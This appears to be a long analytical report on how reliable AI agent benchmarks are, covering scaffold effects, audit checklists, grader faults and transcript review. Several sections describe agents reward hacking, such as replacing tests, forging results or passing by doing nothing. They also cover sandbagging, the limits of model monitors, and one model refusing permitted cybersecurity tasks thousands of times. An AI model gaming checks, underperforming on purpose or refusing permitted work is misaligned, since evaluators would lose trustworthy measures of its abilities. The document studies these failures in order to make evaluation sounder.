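*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) uses 22 benchmarks in HAL and Harbor's index to estimate how well two scaffolds agree on the ranking of the same models. Agreement ranged from 0.151 to 0.852 across the benchmarks, where 1 means complete agreement.

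Their analysis also shows why more tasks often don't help. Let M be the variance that comes from lasting differences between models, S the variance from particular pairings of model and scaffold, and k the number of scaffolds. Even with infinitely many tasks, the reliability of a benchmark's model ranking can't exceed

M / (M + S/k)

If S is half of M, the limit is 0.67 with one scaffold and 0.80 with two. In the real data, adding infinitely many similar tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10.

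Spreading the same number of tasks over nine different benchmarks helped more, raising the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. This projection assumes each benchmark's peculiarities are independent of the others'. All nine come from HAL, so a fault in HAL's own code could affect one model in the same way on every benchmark. The analysis would then count the fault's effect as a lasting difference between models.

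### When a tendency may belong to the harness

Shared faults are a particular problem for claims about a model's tendencies or goals, because people often support these claims by pointing to the same behaviour in several tests.

Suppose an evaluator tests two models on long tasks in coding, web research and office work. In all three tests, model A leaves 40% of its runs unfinished and model B leaves 10%. The evaluator concludes that A tends to give up early, and this looks like a general trait because the same result appeared in three different kinds of work.

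But all three tests stop a run after 60 messages. A usually writes a plan in one message and calls a tool in the next, so many of its runs need about 80 messages. B plans and acts in the same message and rarely needs more than 50. A's runs end early because the harness stops them, not because A gives up. The test designers may not have chosen the limit, since a framework's defaults, such as Inspect's limit on tool output, apply unless someone changes them. If the limit causes nearly all the unfinished runs, the three tests make almost the same error, and together they provide little more evidence than one test would.

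A fourth test with the same limit would probably show the same thing. To separate the two explanations, the evaluator has to change the harness and keep the model and tasks the same, or change the tasks and keep the harness the same:

| Change | If the limit stops A | If A tends to give up |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the limit from 60 messages to 240 | A finishes many more runs | A still stops at about the same point |
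| Use tasks that need about ten messages | A finishes nearly all of them | A still abandons some |
| Have A plan and act in one message | A finishes more runs under the old limit | Little changes |

The most useful design is to run both models on short and long tasks under both limits. This follows Campbell and Fiske's advice to vary the method as well as what the test measures. The evaluator should also rerun the original set-up unchanged, because ordinary variation between runs could otherwise look like an effect of the new limit.

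A third explanation is that A sees how many messages it has left and deliberately wraps up. To test this, the evaluator could allow 240 messages but show a countdown from 60. If A stops after about 60 messages, it is responding to the countdown, which is a real tendency but a different one from giving up when work gets hard. Anthropic used the same approach in its replays of Claude Opus 4.7, changing only the notices that the model saw.

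Before rerunning anything, the evaluator should check how the unfinished runs ended. If most of them stopped at exactly 60 messages, the limit is the likely cause. If A wrote a closing message after 25, the limit can't have cut it off.

Liu and Han's study includes a real case much like this one. OpenCode's poor result with Qwen3.8-27B seems to come partly from a cap on the length of a single reply. When a reply hit the cap, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode didn't. On the larger task set, 34 OpenCode runs ended because a reply hit the cap, and 33 of them failed. Someone who tested the model only in OpenCode might have concluded that it tends to leave difficult work unfinished.

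When Liu and Han raised the cap and reran the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. This gives only weak support for the explanation, since the increase could still be chance (p = 0.076). Evaluators also can't count every run that hit a limit as a false fail, because the run may have been failing anyway. For example, mini-SWE-agent ran out of room for the conversation on 11 of the 45 hardest tasks, but the other two scaffolds, running the same model, failed most of those tasks too.

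The same scaffold can also raise one model's score and lower another's. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models for bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. Scaffolds explained only 0.5% of the variation in results, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. But one scaffold, which splits a question among several copies of the model and combines their answers, lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score for avoiding sycophancy by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The scaffold usually left the answer options out of the parts it gave the copies, so they were often answering a different kind of question. Someone who used only this scaffold could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model is more sycophantic.

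Gringras did not test for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, so we don't yet know whether evidence of scheming depends as much on the scaffold.

Compliance with rules can depend on the scaffold too. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on banking conduct rules in five scaffolds, with 156 cases for each combination. One Qwen model had the highest compliance rate of the four, 93.6%, when the scaffold included a reviewer, and the lowest, 82.1%, when the model had to search for the policy. These rankings are uncertain because the confidence intervals of neighbouring models overlap, but the drop in the Qwen model's score was statistically significant.

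An evaluator who saw only the search scaffold's result might have said that this model tends to break rules. The two results together better support the claim that it breaks rules more often when it has to look them up. A bank can use that finding to choose a scaffold, but it is much weaker evidence about what the model is trying to do, since the model may not have found the rule.

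## What auditing checklists have found

Evaluators often find faults after release, when someone notices a strange score or reads a transcript. A checklist can catch some of them earlier, because reviewers have to answer the same questions about every benchmark. Researchers have used checklists to examine how well benchmarks are built, how easily agents can cheat them, and how much their authors disclose.

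### How the Agentic Benchmark Checklist works

To write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, Zhu and colleagues first listed 78 benchmarks. Eight large AI companies had used most of them in model releases between January 2024 and March 2025, and the search also covered benchmarks that had won awards at academic conferences. Zhu and colleagues then selected 17 that test agents. They based the checklist on good practice in those 17, published bug reports, testing advice from fields such as software engineering, and their own experience of building benchmarks.

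The checklist has 43 items in three parts:

- Task validity (10 items) covers tools, the environment and the correctness of the tasks. For example, authors should provide a solver that completes the tasks automatically.
- Outcome validity (20 items) covers the grader. Only some items apply to each benchmark, depending on how it grades. A grader that searches for a substring should be one that "handles negation modifiers used by agents", such as "not". It should also resist an agent that lists every possible answer.
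- Reporting (13 items) covers what the authors publish, such as the harness, tests of statistical significance, and results for people and for trivial agents.

A benchmark scores 1 on each checklist item it satisfies and 0 on the others. Its score for each part is the average over the items that apply, and its overall score is the average of the three part scores.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) presented the checklist in *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The conference abstract has the same main findings as the preprint.

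### Scores for ten benchmarks

The team applied the checklist to ten of the 17, choosing popular open-source benchmarks that cover a range of skills and grading methods. Zhu, Jin and colleagues' website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, lists the scores as percentages:

| Benchmark | Outcome validity | Task validity | Reporting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | 100 | 90 | 92.3 | 94.1 |
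| Cybench | 100 | 100 | 69.2 | 89.7 |
| GAIA | 100 | 60 | 53.8 | 71.3 |
| τ-bench | 50 | 100 | 46.2 | 65.4 |
| OSWorld | 66.7 | 80 | 46.2 | 64.3 |
| SWE-Lancer | 50 | 80 | 53.8 | 61.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 50 | 100 | 30.8 | 60.3 |
| BIRD | 50 | 60 | 46.2 | 52.1 |
| WebArena | 50 | 40 | 46.2 | 45.4 |
| KernelBench | 0 | 80 | 53.8 | 44.6 |

Of the ten benchmarks, seven have faults in outcome validity, seven have faults in task validity, and all have gaps in their reporting. A benchmark counts towards these totals if it misses even one item, so the totals combine small faults with large ones. MLE-bench counts as having task faults only because its prompt doesn't give the versions of important tools such as Python. WebArena missed six of the ten task items. Among other problems, its rate limits could block agents, nobody had verified the answer key, and an agent that did nothing could pass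 some tasks.

Cybench was the only benchmark to satisfy every applicable checklist item on tasks and outcomes. CAISI still found a few passes in its Cybench transcripts that agents got by looking up answers on the web.

According to Zhu and colleagues, eight of the ten benchmarks don't acknowledge weaknesses in their design or implementation. MLE-bench has the best reporting score, but neither it nor τ-bench publishes a result for a trivial agent.

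### The repairs to CVE-Bench

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to improve CVE-Bench, in which agents attack web applications with known vulnerabilities. (A separate patching benchmark has the same name.) An agent passes if it achieves one of several specified goals, such as taking the site offline. The researchers found two faults that let agents pass without a successful attack.

One fault was in the grading of time-based SQL injection, an attack in which the attacker infers a database's contents from how long it takes to reply. The attacker adds a command that makes the database pause if a guess is correct. The grader looked for this command in the database's log, but a command can appear there without having run. Zhu and colleagues found that this fault inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points.

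The other fault was in the grading of attacks that make the web application contact a forbidden server. The grader checked only whether anything had contacted the server, and the agent could reach it directly because both were on the same network. While running mock tests for the checklist item on automatic solvers, the team noticed that agents succeeded at this attack every time. After the team blocked direct requests, success rates fell by 10%.

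Zhu and colleagues report that the checklist reduced the overestimate by 33 percentage points, which appears to be the 32.5-point effect of the first repair, rounded up. They also report that cybersecurity experts confirmed the reduction, but the case study doesn't describe how the experts checked it.

The repairs show that careful reviewers using the checklist can find serious faults, but are weaker evidence that the reviewers found them because of the checklist. Zhu led the development of CVE-Bench, so the reviewers knew the benchmark well, and the case study doesn't compare their results with those of an ordinary code review. The checklist item they cite for the SQL fault also fits it poorly. It requires the grader to recognise every state that a successful agent could reach, which guards against false fails, but the SQL fault caused false passes. The item seems to have led the reviewers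 to look more closely at the grader, rather than identifying the fault directly.

Other faults may remain. For example, neither repair addresses the server crashes that let agents pass in CAISI's version of CVE-Bench.

### Thirty questions about cheating

Wang and colleagues based the Agent-Eval Checklist on their eight classes of flaw, and they treat the agent as a possible attacker. The checklist has 30 yes-or-no questions in seven groups: isolation, input handling, judge models, scoring, evaluation logic, permissions and adversarial testing.

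For each input the grader reads, a reviewer has to consider what would happen if the agent controlled it. Under other checklist items, authors must never run an agent's text as code, must mark off the agent's answer in a judge's prompt, and must check that the harness actually calls its validation functions.

Benchmark authors should also run an agent that returns only empty responses on every task, and treat any score above zero as a flaw in the benchmark. This would have exposed the τ-bench tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing. Zhu and colleagues' checklist covers trivial agents mainly under reporting, so a benchmark that has never tested one can still get full marks for validity. The stricter rule needs some judgement, though, because leaving the database unchanged is sometimes the right result.

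Several checklist items would also catch ordinary mistakes in grading code. One covers commas, currency symbols and units in numbers. Inspect's numeric matching mishandled amounts such as `\$20` until August 2026. Another item has authors test their text normalisation on answers that should not match. Such a test could have revealed that two of Inspect's scorers gave full marks when the normalised target was empty.

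The checklist also forbids leaving failed or crashed tasks out of the average without disclosing it. An evaluator who used Inspect's default settings and published only the average could break this rule even if Inspect worked as designed.

Wang and colleagues point out that the work of auditing grows with every benchmark and every revision, because someone has to go through all the questions again. This is partly why they built BenchJack, an automated auditor.

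### What twelve papers disclose

Scores from a sound benchmark can be impossible to compare when evaluators leave out details of how they ran it. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) begins with two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. The two teams had used different scaffolds, and one of the scaffolds had changed in the meantime. After an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still didn't know which score to cite.

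They then audited the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four static ones, in which a model simply answers each question. The audit covered five fields, and a paper could score 0, 0.5 or 1 on each:

| Field | What the paper should disclose | Agent benchmarks, mean | Static benchmarks, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Benchmark version, subset and grader version | 0.56 | 1.00 |
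| Harness | Scaffold, tools, stopping rule and environment image | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings | Sampling, number of attempts and run date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, time or money | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | Number of failures of each kind | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers identified the environment image by its digest, a fingerprint computed from the image's exact contents. Some gave a tag, a name that the maintainers can later attach to a different image. The exact image matters because images of the same benchmark can differ in ways that change the score, as IQuestLab's outdated images did.

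Agent benchmarks have a lower average score than other benchmarks because of the identity, cost and failures fields. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the harness field, which applies only to agent benchmarks, lowers their average, but removing that field would slightly lower the agent mean, to 0.36.

The cost scores also seem inconsistent. The paper on MBPP, a static programming benchmark, got full marks for reporting training compute. The original SWE-bench paper also reported training compute but got zero because it left out the cost of running the evaluation. If MBPP had also received zero, the mean for static benchmarks would fall from 0.66 to 0.59.

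One auditor scored all the papers in a single pass, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi expect that a second auditor might change two or three scores. For OSWorld and MLE-bench, the auditor relied on the abstract and the repository's introductory page because the full text failed to load in the chosen format. The exact mean scores are therefore less reliable than simple findings such as the missing digests.

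A low score also doesn't mean that the evaluation was poor, since careful researchers may have left details out of their papers. The audit found omissions but no false statements. It covers only the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so it doesn't measure how well later users report their own runs. Moghadasi and Ghaderi argue that the harness should record these details automatically, because peer reviewers can't easily recover information that nobody wrote down.

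### What each checklist can catch

The three checklists overlap less than their aims might suggest:

| Fault | Agentic Benchmark Checklist | Agent-Eval Checklist | Disclosure audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent can solve the task | Yes | No | No |
| The grader rejects a correct answer in an unusual format | Yes | Partly, for numbers | No |
| The agent can forge the test results | Partly | Yes | No |
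| The environment image changed between two runs | Partly | No | Yes |

The Agent-Eval Checklist mostly guards against false passes. A benchmark could satisfy it and still give agents contradictory instructions or demand a function name that the task description never mentions. Zhu and colleagues' checklist covers both false passes and false failures, but has fewer items on how an agent might tamper with grading. The disclosure audit helps a reader work out why two scores differ, but it can't show that a score is wrong.

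MLE-bench has by far the best reporting score from Zhu and colleagues, at 92.3% compared with 46.2% for WebArena, but it scores lower than WebArena in the disclosure audit, at 0.30 compared with 0.50. One reason is that Zhu and colleagues credit authors for measures such as statistical tests and plans to prevent contamination, while Moghadasi and Ghaderi look for what a reader needs to repeat a run. The auditor's limited access to the MLE-bench paper probably also contributed to the difference.

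The tool items in Zhu and colleagues' checklist cover versions, availability and interruptions, but not whether each tool works as described. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) examines this and reports that MedAgentBench, a set of medical-records tasks, grades changes to a record from the agent's request, without reading the record afterwards. An agent could therefore pass even if the tool failed to save its change.

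All three checklists also give one answer for a whole benchmark, even though faults may affect only some of its tasks. SWE-bench Verified got full marks for having solvable tasks because each came from a real bug that developers had fixed. But OpenAI later found that some of its tests check for features that the task description doesn't mention. Reviewers can discover this only by reading each task. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, argue that human annotators can't reliably catch such faults in complex benchmarks. They use an AI agent to check each task for missing instructions, hidden dependencies on the environment and overly narrow grading.

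### Equal points for unequal faults

A checklist score is a poor guide to how much a fault could change a benchmark's results. SWE-Lancer scores 80% for task validity even though an agent could pass every task by replacing the tests. GAIA scores lower, at 60%, partly because it doesn't specify tool versions or rate limits. Those gaps are much less serious than letting an agent replace the tests.

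Items don't carry equal weight in the overall score either, because each part counts for a third however many items apply. Only one outcome item applies to MLE-bench, whether an agent could exploit its scoring metric, so that item determines a third of the benchmark's score. If the reviewers had marked it as failed, the score would have dropped from 94.1 to 60.8, whereas a reporting item is worth about 2.6 points.

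Benchmarks also get some points for items that don't apply to them. τ-bench uses no external tools or web services, but the reviewers gave it all three points for handling them properly. Cybench got points for discussing the impact of unavoidable flaws because the reviewers had found no such flaws.

Many checklist answers require judgement, and Zhu and colleagues' own answers don't always agree. Their main text criticises WebArena for using a judge model without validating its accuracy or consistency. Their detailed assessment gives WebArena the point because its developers had measured the judge's accuracy. They also use τ-bench as their main example of a task-validity fault, as does Zhu's conference talk, *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. But their assessment gives τ-bench 100% for task validity, because it counts passes by agents that do nothing as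 an outcome fault.

The tallies cover popular benchmarks, which limits what they can show about the field. Heavy use has given outsiders more chances to find faults in these benchmarks, but they may also be better built than obscure ones, so the bias could go either way. Even if the ten were a random sample, seven out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

The tallies are also partly circular, because Zhu and colleagues wrote several checklist items in response to known faults in τ-bench, WebArena and KernelBench, then scored the same benchmarks on those items. The tallies are therefore a useful summary of known weaknesses but a poor test of whether the checklist finds new ones. The newly discovered faults, such as the broken Chrome tasks in OSWorld, are better evidence that it does.

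The scores also apply only to the benchmarks as they were when the team assessed them. The maintainers of τ-bench's later edition have since fixed many tasks, though it is unclear whether the checklist prompted any of this. Zhu and colleagues' website invites others to submit assessments and repairs, but every score in its table comes from the checklist team.

### A passed checklist and a faulty run

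Zhu and colleagues found no vulnerabilities in how SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench were implemented and described both evaluation processes as secure, but BenchJack's attacks later passed nearly every task on both benchmarks.

The attacks also succeeded on OSWorld and WebArena, the other two benchmarks in both studies. MLE-bench has the highest checklist score of the four and WebArena the lowest, yet one round of repairs protected WebArena much better than MLE-bench. These results give no reason to think that a high score on the Agentic Benchmark Checklist means a benchmark is hard to cheat, though four benchmarks are too few to establish a pattern and the MLE-bench attack needed internet access.

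A correct checklist answer about a benchmark doesn't show that a particular harness ran it properly. τ-bench satisfied all ten task items, but Generalist episodes on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard still went ungraded. An item on whether the harness calls its validation functions might also have missed this fault, because the harness did call the grader in about half of the Generalist episodes.

*BenchShield* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 456 transcripts, of which 314 contained reward hacking. A review of the benchmark's files could identify weaknesses before any agent ran, but the ordinary records almost never showed whether an attempted hack affected the score. Certifying a run therefore requires both a review of the files and evidence recorded by the harness during the run.

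### Components that benchmarks share

None of the three checklists has a section on components that a benchmark shares with others. Reviewers could complete every item for two benchmarks without noticing that both call the same grading function.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi come closest to making shared faults traceable. They want papers to report the scaffold and grader versions and the digest of the environment image. If enough papers did this, someone who found a faulty version could look up every result that depended on it. But their proposed template has no separate field for the framework's version or for contractors, so a search could miss results affected by one of Inspect's prompt functions, or tests that used the same misconfigured environment from Irregular.

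Checklist authors could cover these gaps by adding an item that asks benchmark authors to list the framework and its version, any grading code or base images they took from elsewhere, and the firms that built or checked the tasks. A reader of a result from Inspect could then check UK AISI's changelog to see which faults the maintainers had fixed since that version.

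## Finding faults after release and correcting published scores

Checklists deal mainly with a benchmark's design. Faults that depend on a particular model, scaffold or software version appear only in finished runs. Evaluators find them by reading transcripts, repeating runs in another scaffold, or recomputing scores. Getting the published scores corrected is often harder than finding the fault.

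### What transcripts have revealed

Kapoor and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times for the first results of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), at a cost of about $40,000. The logs contain 2.5 billion tokens (word fragments) of model calls, far more than people could read, so the team used Docent, which uses language models to search and summarise transcripts, on four of the nine benchmarks.

The search exposed a leak in Few-Shot, a scaffold that shows the model worked examples before each task in the airline part of τ-bench. Some of the examples were tasks from the test. The team had already paid for the runs when it found the leak, and it withdrew the results.

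The leak would have been hard to spot from the scores. In the archived records that Liu later re-graded, Few-Shot scored higher than the Tool-Calling scaffold with five of nine models and lower with the other four. Few-Shot averaged about 0.42 and Tool-Calling about 0.39. GPT-4.1 scored 0.51 in Few-Shot and 0.29 in Tool-Calling, but DeepSeek V3 scored 0.22 in Few-Shot and 0.38 in Tool-Calling.

Kapoor and colleagues also found that the prompt's instruction not to guess lowered scores on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks. Some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, found the right information but withheld the answer because they weren't sure it was sufficient.

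The UK AI Security Institute found a more serious problem in its 6,390 cybersecurity runs. Its researchers read a sample of failed runs by hand, then measured simple features of all the transcripts, such as length. About 30% of one model's transcripts were around 800 messages long, and in these, 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The model usually typed these refusals into the tool for submitting the flag, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

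The harness had recorded all these refusals as failures, so the institute could not tell whether the model could do the tasks. A plot of transcript lengths was enough to reveal the problem.

The institute also had a language model label messages in a small set of tasks, but it did not validate the labels. This labeling flagged almost nothing for one developer's newest model, but a keyword search of the transcripts found a usage-policy warning in 31% of that model's runs.

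*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) sets out a general procedure for this work. The procedure starts with the purpose of the analysis, and the paper's example uses logs from Inspect's version of Cybench to check whether the evaluation itself worked.

### Faults in half of the airline tasks

Transcripts can also show that a task is wrong. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined τ-bench's airline tasks using runs by 13 models. They looked for tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively worse. They gave judge models the prompt, transcript and reference solution, but not the recorded result, to assess whether the run should have passed. The researchers also checked each question by hand.

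They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the reference solution conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had database or grading errors.

Without the faulty tasks, the average pass^5 (five successes in five attempts) rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. This implies that the agents averaged only about 1.6% on those tasks.

Removing tasks that agents usually fail will raise an average even if the tasks are sound, so this result depends on the manual check. Cuadron and colleagues had already found many of the same faults, which supports the check because Kirgis and colleagues learned of those findings only after finishing their own analysis. But the 40.0% score covers only the 25 remaining tasks, and agents might do better or worse on repaired versions of the others.

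The transcripts also showed differences between models with similar scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the customer pushes the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

### How often model reviewers are wrong

Most of this work relies on models to read transcripts, so its accuracy depends on how often those models make mistakes. METR (2025) published MALT, a set of 10,919 transcripts from 21 models on 403 tasks. Its labels cover reward hacking and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately hides what it can do. The best model reviewers reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging (1 is perfect).

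Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated the tests with newer reviewers, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. When they allowed false alarms on 5% of clean runs, the best reviewers caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* appears to describe the same study. It reports that GPT-5 caught 98% of reward hacking, and that there were 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches.

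That ratio depends heavily on how common cheating is. Suppose a reviewer catches 98% of cheating, raises false alarms on 5% of clean runs, and reads 10,000 transcripts:

| Share of runs with cheating | Real catches | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (about o3's rate on RE-Bench) | 2,940 | 350 | 89% |
| 3% | 294 | 485 | 38% |
| 0.3% (about CAISI's minimum for SWE-bench Verified) | 29 | 499 | 6% |

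OpenTools' ratio is close to the middle row. In the bottom row, someone would have to check about 18 alarms to find one real case.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested cannot feasibly catch nearly every case of bad behaviour, but are extremely useful for estimating how common it is. But these estimates become unreliable when the behaviour is rare. An evaluator can correct the share of flagged runs with the formula given earlier for judge models, but must know the reviewer's false-alarm rate. For example, an evaluator might think this rate is 4% when it is really 5%. If 30% of runs contain cheating, the estimate is 30.7%, which is close enough for most purposes. If only 0.3% do, the estimate is 1.4%, more than four times the true rate.

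The test data has weaknesses too. METR did not review 8,229 of its supposedly clean transcripts by hand and expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong. A test that counts them all as clean will score some correct detections as false alarms. Most of the sandbagging examples are artificial. Researchers told a model to sabotage its work and then removed mentions of the instruction from its reasoning, so natural cases may look different.

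*Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports better results from a smaller check. Reviewers from three model families each flagged all five runs known to contain cheating, and people agreed with the verdicts in 15 reports sampled from the main experiments. But a reviewer that misjudges 5% of runs would still judge 15 in a row correctly almost half the time.

Using one model to review every transcript can also create a shared fault. When METR investigated an attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of AI agents, it had about 1,300 transcripts to examine and spent roughly $400,000 on model calls. According to Hall and Thompson, METR warned that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Reviewing more transcripts with the same model would not correct this error.

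Some researchers think evaluators should rely less on transcripts. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a proposal by Roth and colleagues to plant shortcuts in the environment, so that the harness can detect with certainty when an agent takes one. This avoids the reviewer's errors but measures only planted shortcuts, so it would not have found the leaked examples in Few-Shot.

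In response to a similar objection, Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one behaviour in a transcript is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. They also recommend comparing a model reviewer's labels with human labels on transcripts that weren't used to write its instructions. A model checked this way can be a useful filter, as long as a person confirms any finding that would change a score.

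Since August 2026, Artificial Analysis has scored Terminal-Bench attempts as zero when its reviewer flags them, but *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* notes that it publishes no rates. A successful run that the reviewer wrongly flags counts as a failure. If the reviewer wrongly flagged 5% of honest successes, an honest agent that completes 80% of the tasks would score 76%.

### CORE-Bench in a second scaffold

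Running the same model in another scaffold can show whether a low score comes from the model. A clear example is CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents reproduce the computations in research papers. HAL had tested models on it in CORE-Agent, a scaffold built for the benchmark. When Kapoor and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 in an updated scaffold based on Claude Code, it scored 77.8%, much higher than in CORE-Agent. After they corrected some grading errors by hand, the score rose to 95.5%, and they declared the benchmark solved.

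HAL's home page shows only the top three entries for each benchmark. Third on CORE-Bench Hard is Claude Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent, at 51.1%. If the leaderboard includes Opus 4.5's run in CORE-Agent, that run scored at most 51.1%. The new scaffold would then have added at least 26 points to the same model's score, and manual grading another 17 or 18.

The percentages fit a test of 45 tasks, in which case manual grading turned eight failures into passes. Kirgis and colleagues attribute the underestimate to overly strict confidence intervals, meaning the grader accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers. They also mention a scoring bug in METR's HCAST that led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

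The two corrections were not applied equally across the leaderboard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 62.2% in Claude Code, but the home page gives no manually corrected score for it. A fair comparison therefore sets its 62.2% against Opus 4.5's 77.8%, the score before manual correction, rather than the corrected 95.5%.

A score gap between two scaffolds also doesn't show which part of the scaffold caused it. Kirgis and colleagues note that developers' training can make models perform worse in open-source scaffolds. Someone would still have to read the transcripts from both to find the cause.

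### Task versions in Inspect Evals

When maintainers repair a task, readers need to know whether old and new scores are comparable. Inspect Evals, the collection of ready-made evaluations for Inspect, gives every task a version such as 3-A. Under the rules in its *Task Versioning* document, the number goes up when a change could affect results, such as a new prompt, a scoring fix or a different dataset. The letter advances when a change affects how people call the task from their own code. Each new version also needs a changelog entry.

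Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* uses MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, as an example. Version 3-A, from 19 February 2026, skips a whale-recognition competition because its data was no longer available. A week later, version 4-B raised the time limit for each sample to six minutes and added processor and memory settings.

Suppose an evaluator tests GPT-4o on version 3, upgrades, and then tests GPT-5 on version 4. The scores are 90.9% and 95.5%, but GPT-5 had more time. The evaluator can either rerun GPT-4o on the new version or test GPT-5 on the old one. Inspect Evals gives these illustrative scores:

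| Model | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5 | 94.0% | 95.5% |

The gap is 4.6 points when the two models are scored on different versions, but 3.1 points if both use version 3 and 3.5 if both use version 4. About a quarter to a third of the apparent improvement comes from the change in the test. The standard errors in the example range from 4.4 to 7 points, so even the 4.6-point gap counts as noise by Inspect Evals' rule of thumb.

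Readers can use the version number to spot a possible break, but not to determine how large it is or which models it favours. Finding out requires new runs, which are expensive for agent benchmarks. The number also tracks the task rather than the whole framework. For example, Inspect's October 2026 fix to `exact()` changed a scorer that many tasks can call. Someone checking for that fault would need the version of Inspect itself, which the log records separately.

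### Five checks for leaderboards

Liu proposes five checks that would have exposed the errors in HAL and τ²-bench:

- Report the graded fraction. Each score should come with the share of episodes that reached the grader. A row that read "accuracy 0.30, graded 51%" would have warned readers about HAL's Generalist.
- Calculate costs from the outermost call only, and print the ratio between the total for all logged calls and the total for the outermost ones. A ratio of exactly two is a clear sign of double counting.
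- Record who took each action: the agent, the simulated user or the grader. The grader should also replay the reference solution in a separate environment or write to a separate list.
- Name the grader version and the task data behind every score. Anyone who re-grades old runs should publish the changes for each task, and the command should stop if too many tool replies differ from the recorded ones.
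- Put a list of known errors inside each downloadable archive. It should identify the affected records and explain how to correct them, in a form that software can read.

Each check needs only a few lines of code and no change to the tasks. The third check also matters for reading transcripts, because a reviewer can't judge an agent's behaviour from a log that mixes in the grader's actions.

The maintainers of τ²-bench already do some of this. They have published both the old and new banking scores, and since release 2.0.0 they have shown results from the 1.x and 2.0 versions on separate leaderboard tabs, with a warning that they aren't comparable. A volunteer has proposed a limit on mismatched tool replies for the re-grading command, but the maintainers had not accepted it when Liu wrote.

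Liu designed the checks around four known errors, so catching those four is expected, but the checks would miss others. A graded fraction of 100% shows that the grader ran every time, but the grader could still reject answers in bold type, as Inspect's multiple-choice grader once did. The graded fraction would also look normal for the model that refused tasks in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, because the harness graded those refusals.

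### Failed runs missing from reports

Liu's graded fraction extends an earlier proposal in *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026; a different Liu). *Rollout Cards* examined 50 popular repositories of code for training and evaluating models to see what each did when a run crashed, a judge returned nonsense or the environment failed. None of the 50 reported the number of failed, errored or skipped runs next to the main score.

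The audit has 51 entries because one repository handles failures in two ways. In 31 entries, the software dropped failed runs without reporting how many. In 11, it counted them in the score, and in nine it logged them but did not show them with the result. The same crash could therefore lower an agent's score or be left out of it, depending on the repository.

Masters and colleagues also found 37 cases in which two pieces of software could report different success rates, costs or times from comparable evidence. When they re-graded saved outputs under different rules, scores changed by up to 20.9 points. On τ-bench, changing the grader reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

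The 20.9-point change matches a case from MLE-bench, where the pass rate is either 34.2% or 13.3% depending on what counts as a pass. This is a choice of definition rather than a fault, and either number is fine to report if the paper states its definition. Comparing the two can mislead someone who doesn't know that the definitions differ.

Their remedy is to publish a "rollout card" with each result. The card holds the full record of the agent's runs, or rollouts, including the task, the agent's actions, what the environment returned, and any failures. It also includes the rule used to calculate each score and lists what that rule left out, such as skipped runs or timing data. If privacy or licensing prevents full publication, the card lists what is missing and why.

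Researchers can use saved records to answer questions that the original team never asked. Masters and colleagues reanalysed four public releases without running any agents. In the release from GAP, a test of tool safety, 20.6% of the responses certified as safe in that test also included forbidden tool calls.

A complete record can still be wrong, though. HAL published unusually full records, but most of its airline records listed the grader's actions as the agent's. Rollout cards would make such errors easier to find, but someone would still have to check for them.

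### Why corrections seldom reach old numbers

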